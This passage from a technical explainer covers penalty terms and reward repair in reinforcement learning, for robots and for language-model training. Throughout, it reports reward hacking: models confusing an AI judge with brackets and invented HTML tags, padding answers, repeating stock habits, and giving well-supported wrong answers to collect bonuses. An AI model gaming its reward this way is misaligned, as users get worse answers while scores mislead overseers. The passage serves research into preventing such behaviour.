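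The identity applies to undiscounted sums of rewards, but the agent trained with a discount factor of 0.95. It earns a proxy point when it picks up dirt, and is penalised for still carrying it only at the last step. When 14 or more steps remain, that penalty is worth at most 2 × 0.95^14, or about 0.98 points, at the time of the pickup. Picking up a patch and never delivering it can therefore slightly increase the discounted return, even at a weight of 2. The repaired agent must have ended the episode holding a patch, because its reported totals are 3 proxy points, 2 deliveries and a cost of 1, with no covering. Osei nevertheless describes it as free of this behaviour. Osei attributes the undelivered dirt to unfinished learning, but discounting may also have contributed.

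The experiment is weak evidence that the penalty alone repaired the behaviour, because Osei trained on a single layout and gave demonstrations and extra episodes only to the penalised agent. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and the agent then made fewer deliveries, falling back towards the unpenalised agent's total. As in SafeLife, the penalty discouraged the bad behaviour but did not teach the agent the good one.

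Osei also proves a stronger guarantee but does not test it on a trained agent. If the software never lets the cost of an episode exceed K, the true return is at least the proxy return minus K in every episode. With K = 1, a robot that earns 3 proxy points must have delivered at least two patches. Blocking the cover action after K uses would enforce most of this limit, but the software would also have to stop the robot from picking up dirt that it has no time to deliver.

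For rules that are harder to count, the designer can write a formal specification. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, use temporal logic, a notation for describing what happens over time, such as "never touch a wall" or "do not enter the room until the door is open". Their software turns each formula into a monitor, a small program that reads the state at every step and computes a reward. The monitor scores how well the agent is satisfying the formula from 0 to 1, whereas most earlier monitors only checked whether the agent had satisfied the whole formula, so feedback was rare. The agent also sees the monitor's memory, because otherwise it could not tell whether it had already broken a rule.

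Once the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less at every remaining step. As with ending the episode early, the agent loses at least what it would still have earned. Suppose that delivery episodes last 100 steps, that rewards build up evenly and that collisions happen halfway through on average. With the fixed reward at zero, the careful robot loses 3 points in a collision and the fast one loses 4, so their average returns are 5.94 and 6.8, and fast driving is still best. Careful driving is better only if the fixed reward is below about −0.06 per step.

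A violation near the end of the episode forfeits little reward under this rule, so a robot could drive carefully at first and speed up on its last few trips. If the reward also has negative terms, a fixed reward of zero can make a violation worthwhile, as it did for the car that learned to crash on the ring road. Like a written penalty, a monitor only covers what someone thought to specify. The designer has to supply code that scores each basic statement in every state, so a rule about comfort requires a measure of comfort.

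### A correction learned from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use people's judgments of which of two episodes went better in a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the designer's proxy reward and adds a correction g, a neural network that gives a number for each step:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The method starts with g = 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
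2. Record episodes from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask people which episode they prefer in each pair, one from each policy.
4. Fit g to all the answers collected so far.

To fit g, the method assumes that a person prefers episode A to episode B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the episode's return under the repaired reward. The loss, which the fitting makes as small as possible, has three parts. One part is small when this formula gives a high probability to the answers that people gave. Another part penalises any correction to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The last part applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly and penalises any correction to the preferred episode.

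The last part matters because a wrong ranking can be fixed in two ways. Suppose the delivery robot's reward has no collision penalty, and a person prefers a careful episode with 6 deliveries to a fast one with 8 deliveries and a crash. The correction can add points to the careful episode or subtract them from the fast one, and the loss favours subtracting, so the correction tends to work as a learned penalty. If the fast robot makes 8 deliveries without crashing, the person may well prefer that episode, which the proxy also ranks higher, and the loss keeps the correction near zero. Comparing the two kinds of fast episode helps the network learn to penalise the crash and not the speed.

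For the formula to give a 90 percent chance that the person prefers the careful episode, its return must be 2.2 points higher than that of the crash episode, so the correction must subtract 4.2 points for the crash. Careful driving becomes the best policy only at 7.1 points, so the next round would again produce a fast robot and more comparisons. More consistent answers push the correction higher, but comparisons between single episodes only show that a crash is worse than two missed deliveries, and give little information on how much worse. The designer would learn more about this by asking people to choose between lotteries, as in the checks before training.

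Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations, and it matched or outperformed every alternative, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons. The final policies also outperformed the reference policy in all four, including the glucose simulation, whose proxy favoured cheap treatment over health. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted political cost, and the reference policy imitated strategies that governments had used. In another pandemic test, they reduced the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its true weight, and the method repaired that reward too.

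A program answered the comparison questions using the true reward, with some random errors. The pandemic simulation required 6,241 comparisons per round, which would take a person over 100 hours at one minute each. In the gridworld, performance declined when the researchers doubled the noise in the answers, so that a pair that people would judge correctly 90 percent of the time was judged correctly only 75 percent of the time.

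The reference policy does not have to be good, because its role is to provide a contrast, and replacing it with a randomly initialised one made little difference. The original reward does matter, and the method failed in the gridworld when it started from a random reward. Under strong assumptions, including error-free answers, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the learned policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. It may still fall short of the best policy, because once people and the proxy both prefer the new policy to the reference, there is little reason for the correction to change.

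When a new agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than the agents used in the repair, results were the same or better in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but performance eventually got worse in the glucose simulation. The designer should therefore train the final agent for about as many steps as those earlier agents, or collect more comparisons if it trains for longer.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

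If nobody can judge the episodes either, the designer can restrict how far the agent moves from a policy that already behaves acceptably. Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for this distance from the proxy return, in a method called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Many language model developers use a similar penalty, based only on the choice of actions. ORPO measures how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, using the chi-squared divergence:

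χ² = Σ (new share)² / (reference share) − 1

The sum covers all combinations, and each share is the fraction of steps the policy spends on one. In the earlier example of two delivery robots that differ only at corners, the careful one brakes at 90 percent of corners and the fast one at 10 percent, and corners make up 10 percent of the steps. The careful robot takes a corner without braking in 1 percent of its steps and the fast one in 9 percent, so this combination contributes 0.09²/0.01 = 0.81. Braking at corners contributes about 0.001 and the steps away from corners 0.9. The sum is about 1.71, and subtracting 1 gives a χ² of about 0.71. If the careful robot always braked at corners, the divergence would be infinite, and the fast policy would be ruled out however high its proxy return.

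The size of the penalty depends on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. The new policy is certain to beat the reference on true reward if its average proxy reward per step exceeds the reference's by more than √(1 − r²) × √χ², measured in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the reference policy. With r = 0.7 and the χ² above, this certainty requires a gain of more than 0.60 standard deviations. The required gain grows as the correlation weakens or χ² increases.

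Liu and colleagues go further and train the agent to maximise its return under the worst of all rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Their "linear" version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The table shows results from the pandemic simulation, where the proxy again omits political cost. The methods trained on the proxy alone, and the returns are averages over five runs.

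| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | −12.01 | −12.01 |
| ORPO | −10.61 | −12.84 |
| ORPO with a better distance estimate | −11.06 | −11.06 |
| Worst-case training | −11.01 | −11.01 |
| Worst-case training, linear | −5.93 | −9.90 |

The original version of ORPO raised the proxy return by 1.4 points and lowered the true return by 0.83, so the distance penalty did not prevent the harm it was meant to. Liu and colleagues found that the network estimating the distance was undertrained. With more training, the true return rose above the reference's. The gap between the proxy and true returns is the political cost, which was zero for two of the repaired policies. The linear version had the highest political cost but also the best true return, because its gains on the other terms were larger.

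In the traffic simulation, by contrast, the original ORPO had a better true return than worst-case training (−666 against −750), and both improved on the reference policy's −1,004. Guarding against many possible rewards can reduce performance on the actual one.

These methods also need a value for r, which the designer doesn't know. In the pandemic simulation, worst-case training with r between 0.1 and 0.4 produced true returns of −16 to −19, much worse than the reference policy. With r between 0.7 and 0.9, true returns were about −11. Liu and colleagues chose 0.7 because it gave the best worst-case return, a measure that does not require the true reward. If the designer can get true scores for even a small sample of steps, they can estimate r directly.

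A strong penalty on distance from the reference policy keeps the agent from improving much on that policy, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their repair method with distance-penalised training, using the true reward to choose the distance measure and the strength of its penalty. Distance-penalised training still did worse than repairing the reward, because some of the reference policies were too weak to be worth staying close to.

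## Penalty terms in the training of language models

When developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, their most common safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy. They also subtract points for long answers, repetition and unnecessary searches. If one of these penalties is missing or too small, the score can rise while the answers get worse. The same can happen with a robot, but worse answers are harder to detect than worse robot behavior.

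### How a language model learns from a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The model is the policy, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Most training software gives a single reward for the finished answer, so an episode usually consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward.

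Training starts from a model that can already write, because it has learned to predict huge amounts of text and to imitate sample answers. The software has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores each one, and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources for the score. In the oldest method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In another, a language model judges the answers. For mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run tests. All three are proxy rewards, and no formula exists for the true objective, which includes qualities such as truthfulness and tone.

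Developers usually combine the score with one or more penalties:

| Penalty | Cost it measures | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Distance from the original model | Keeps answers in the range where the reward is reliable |
| Length | Words beyond what the answer needs | Stops padding |
| Repetition and format | Loops, stock phrases, a missing final answer | Keeps answers readable and checkable |
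| Tool use | Number of searches, or duplicate searches | Stops wasted calls |

### What the KL penalty does

Write q(y) for the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and p(y) for the probability under the model in training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

KL = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The sum covers all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the new model favours answers that the original considered unlikely. If r(y) is the proxy reward and b is the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

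J = Σ p(y) r(y) − b × KL

The best policy has a simple form:

p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take logarithms of the formula for p*, which gives r(y) = b ln[p*(y)/q(y)] + b ln Z. Putting this into J and collecting terms leaves

J = b ln Z − b Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/p*(y)]

The first part does not depend on p. The sum in the second part is another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. So J is highest at p*. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this result as tilting the original model towards high-reward answers. An answer that the original model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

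Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question. The honest answer has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1, and the original model gives it 99 percent of the time. The other answer exploits a flaw in the reward model. It has a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −1, and the original model gives it 1 percent of the time. With b = 1, the new probabilities of the honest answer and the exploit are proportional to 0.99 × e = 2.69 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.20, so the exploit's probability rises to about 7 percent.

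| Weight b | Share of exploits | Mean proxy reward | Proxy reward minus penalty | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 7% | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 36% | 1.71 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 2.78 | 1.65 | −0.78 |
| 0 | 100% | 3.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

Both versions of the proxy score rise as the weight falls, while the true reward falls at every step. The exploit's probability more than doubles as the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and it reaches one half at b = 2/ln 99, or about 0.44. This change is continuous, whereas the delivery robot switched policies at a single weight.

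The formula depends on the proxy reward and not the true reward, so the penalty restrains good changes as much as bad ones. If the second answer were a real improvement with a true reward of 3, a weight of 1 would still limit its probability to 7 percent. A developer who trusts the proxy reward completely has no reason to keep the penalty.

The formula also describes the end of training, which real runs may not reach. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, in simplified models trained without a KL penalty, wrong rewards have little effect over a given length of training if the original model is sufficiently unlikely to give the answers concerned. In their simplest case, training raises an answer's score inside the model at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. With the two answers above,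 an exploit that starts at 1 percent needs about 27 units of training time to reach 50 percent, while one that starts at 0.01 percent needs about 2,500. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer lowers the critical KL weight only from 0.44 to 0.22. Short runs can therefore look safe with a penalty that is too weak for long ones.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a model moves away from its starting point. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold model's score for its answers first rose and then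 fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score after reinforcement learning roughly followed

gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted numbers and the original model scores 0. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the score is back at 0 when d = e^(α/β). A model that moves about 2.7 times as far as the best distance therefore loses everything it had gained. The formula does not hold very close to the starting point. For a simpler method that writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose that form from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

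When Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A weaker penalty let the model move further along the same curve, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalty increased the proxy score without a measurable gain in the gold score. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warned that the finding could depend heavily on the training settings.

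Stopping at the right time can replace the KL penalty only if someone can see the gold score, which is possible only in an experiment. The amount of human data also matters, since proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes proxy reward rising while true quality falls, especially when preference data is scarce.

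The larger language model did not over-optimise more, as the gold scores of the models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. In the traffic and pandemic simulations of Pan and colleagues, larger networks often did more harm, so a developer can't assume that size has the same effect on different kinds of agent.

### Training with and without the KL penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares runs with and without the penalty on grade-school maths problems. In one set of runs, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a small language model was shown the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both sets also rewarded correct formatting. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

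| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No KL penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the AI judge and no penalty, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then fell. The answers filled with brackets and invented HTML tags that confused the judge, and the larger model ended far worse than it began. With the program, the penalty brought no benefit and limited the smaller model's gains. Only the smaller model's results are averaged over several runs, so the larger model's 1.9 percent may be an unusually bad outcome, but the gap of more than 50 points is too large to dismiss.

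Ackermann and colleagues found a milder effect with a learned reward model on general instructions. They measured how often a third model rated the trained model's answer above a reference answer. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the rate was 26.3 percent before training, 44.2 percent after training without the penalty and 52.8 percent after training with it. They stopped these runs early based on the same kind of comparison, which probably limited the damage.

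According to Ackermann and colleagues, developers who use programmed checks have generally dropped the KL penalty, although some keep it for stability. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, a strong KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the proposed method. Ackermann and colleagues' alternative penalises sharp changes in the training objective instead of distance from the original model. It did better than the KL penalty in all four rows of the table, reaching 67.8 percent in the last one.

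A real improvement can also lower the return. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that near the end of training with a KL penalty, further reducing the probability of bad answers should lower the average return. The penalised policy p* already has the highest return available, so any safer policy must score lower.

### Length and repetition

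*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained with a reward that did not penalize long answers. The model named the emotions a person showed in a video, and the reward measured how well its words matched a reference list. The measure ignored synonyms, so extra words did not lower the reward, and each new one was another chance of a match. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words. The paper proposes three length penalties of different strictness, each multiplied by the matching score rather than subtracted from it.

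A reward can also contain an unintended length penalty. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) rewarded each token with its log-probability under a model that had learned from expert answers. A log-probability is never above zero, so every extra token lowers the total. If the average is −0.5 per token, a 10-token answer scores −5 and a 100-token answer scores −50, so the best policy is to stop almost at once. They corrected this by subtracting the log-probability of the same token under an earlier version of the model.

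Removing that correction made a judge prefer the new model to its starting point less often. The rate fell from 60.6 to 49.8 percent for one 8-billion-parameter model and to well below 50 percent for others. The correction subtracts a negative number, which adds points, so removing it lowers the reward for every answer, like deleting the delivery robot's bonus for collision-free episodes.

The way software combines penalties can also cancel them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a reward for a maths problem that subtracts 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning in a loop and 0.5 for omitting the marked final answer, but never falls below 0. A response that scores 0.5 for its reasoning but has no marked answer already gets 0, so looping doesn't lower its reward. The loop penalty therefore has no effect on the weakest responses, where loops may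 well be most common.

A reward model that scores answers one at a time can't detect repetition that does harm only across many conversations. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models to reply to counselling patients and to write short stories. With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

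The Dynalize method writes new penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for habits that seem to raise the reward model's scores, and can add one new penalty. A second model checks every answer against the current list, and the software subtracts 0.5 points for each match. The table compares results at the end of training with and without these penalties.

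| Task | Training | Reward model score | Quality benchmark at the end | Benchmark at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 1.00 | 3.39 | 3.69 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 0.92 | 3.84 | 3.92 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 12.19 | 56.0 | 58.9 |
| Stories | With penalties | 10.93 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

The reward model score excludes the penalties in every row, so the higher scores without penalties come from a change in behaviour, not from how the score is calculated. Over 90 percent of the unpenalised counselling replies showed at least one of the habits that Dynalize had found, with more than four per reply on average. The penalised replies averaged fewer than two.

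The timing of a penalty matters because the software compares answers within a group. If all 16 answers to a prompt have the same habit, subtracting 0.5 from each leaves their scores relative to the average unchanged, so the model learns nothing from the penalty. If 99 percent of stories contain a certain word, only about 15 percent of groups of 16 include a story without it. A penalty works best while the habit is still uncommon, but Dynalize can only find a habit that has already appeared in several answers.

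### Excess tool calls

Many language models can call tools such as a search engine. Unnecessary searches waste time and money, but a model that never searches may guess. Verma (2026) trained a question-answering agent with 4 billion parameters to search an encyclopedia, as described in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. The reward combined F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the answer's words overlap with the correct ones, with a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and three penalties, for the number of searches, duplicate searches and malformed tool calls.

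When Verma kept only the F1 term in the reward, the agent made many near-identical searches without answering better, and learning stalled. Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Verma reports no rise in training reward and says training collapsed, so a rising score did not hide the worse behaviour. Verma's explanation is that several terms keep pushing the model in different directions after one of them stops teaching it anything. The run removed all four other terms at once, so it cannot show which one had prevented the repeated searches. Verma began removing the terms one at a time, but paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250 and had no result for the run without the duplicate-search penalty.

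The rising score came from a different run, in which the reward was a weighted sum of all five terms. By step 1,000 the training score had reached about 0.50, while the share of test questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8 percent at step 500 to 19.9 percent. The agent was making about one search per question, and about 88 percent of its answers had support in the retrieved text. It had apparently learned that searching once and giving a well-supported wrong answer earned the bonus and avoided the penalties. Some of Verma's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset, so part of the fall may be noise if these figures come from tests of that size. The later collapse at step 1,302 happened again after Verma doubled the maximum answer length, which ruled out truncation as the main cause.

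Verma fixed this by multiplying the other four terms by a gate that is 0 when F1 is 0 and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. The agent could no longer collect the bonus for a wrong answer. But the gate also switches off the penalties, so a completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent made one search or twenty. Gating only the bonuses is safer, although an agent that often fails may then learn not to search at all.

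An added term became a target in a similar way in the work of Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*. They trained a model to decide which of two long answers is better, using search tools to check facts. The reward was 1 for the right verdict plus 0.5 for choosing suitable tools, and the tool points counted only when the verdict was right. They also tried three variations:

- Without the tool term, the model avoided searching and guessed, and its accuracy dropped.
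- With the tool term's weight doubled, accuracy did not change significantly.
- With tool points paid whatever the verdict, the model searched far too much, both in training and in testing.

When tool points were independent of the verdict, a wrong verdict could earn half as much as a right one. The variants' rewards had different ranges, so Hu and colleagues rescaled all the training curves to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled curves are still not comparable, because a curve that includes tool points can rise through tool use alone.

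Removing the tool terms had opposite effects in the two projects. Verma mostly removed penalties on searching, and the agent then searched too much. Hu and colleagues removed a bonus for searching, and their model then hardly searched. The models' initial behavior probably mattered too. A developer who drops a tool term should count the searches before and after, because even the direction of the change is hard to predict.

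### What carries over from robots and simulations

The penalty arithmetic and the reward ablation procedure are the same for a language model as for a robot. The penalized quantities are often easier to measure than collisions, because software can count the tokens and searches in every answer and compute the KL divergence.

The true objective is much harder to measure for language models than for simulations. Pan and colleagues could write the true reward for a traffic simulation as a formula and compute it after each run. Researchers who train language models usually have to use another model as a stand-in, and that model may share the faults of the one under test. In Ackermann and colleagues' test on general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preferences and the final comparisons. Baldo and colleagues used the same model to propose the penalties and judge the benchmark in their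 counselling task. They repeated the evaluation with other judges to check for shared faults, and with Kimi K3 the penalised model again did better, scoring 4.05 against 3.59.

Mathematics and code come closest to a simulation, since a program can check the result. But Shang and colleagues point out that these checks usually ignore the intermediate steps of a proof or calculation and sometimes misread the final answer. They add that unit tests for code are always incomplete. Developers who remove the KL penalty because the reward is "verifiable" are relying on the check to cover everything they care about.

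A language model also starts from a policy that already does much of what people want, so staying close to that policy preserves much of this behavior. A robot that learns from scratch has no such policy, so its designer has to supply a reference policy.

Fixing one flaw is also less likely to be enough with a reward model than with a hand-written reward. If a robot collides too often, the designer can measure collisions and add a penalty. A reward model has no list of terms to inspect, and the people who train it may not know which habits it rewards. Baldo and colleagues tried to repair theirs by adding about 15,000 comparisons that marked down the habits Dynalize had found to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was as accurate as the old one on test comparisons, at about 78.5 percent. When they trained a language model on it without penalties, the reward model's score again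 kept rising while benchmark performance fell, and the habits Dynalize found were mostly different from the earlier ones.
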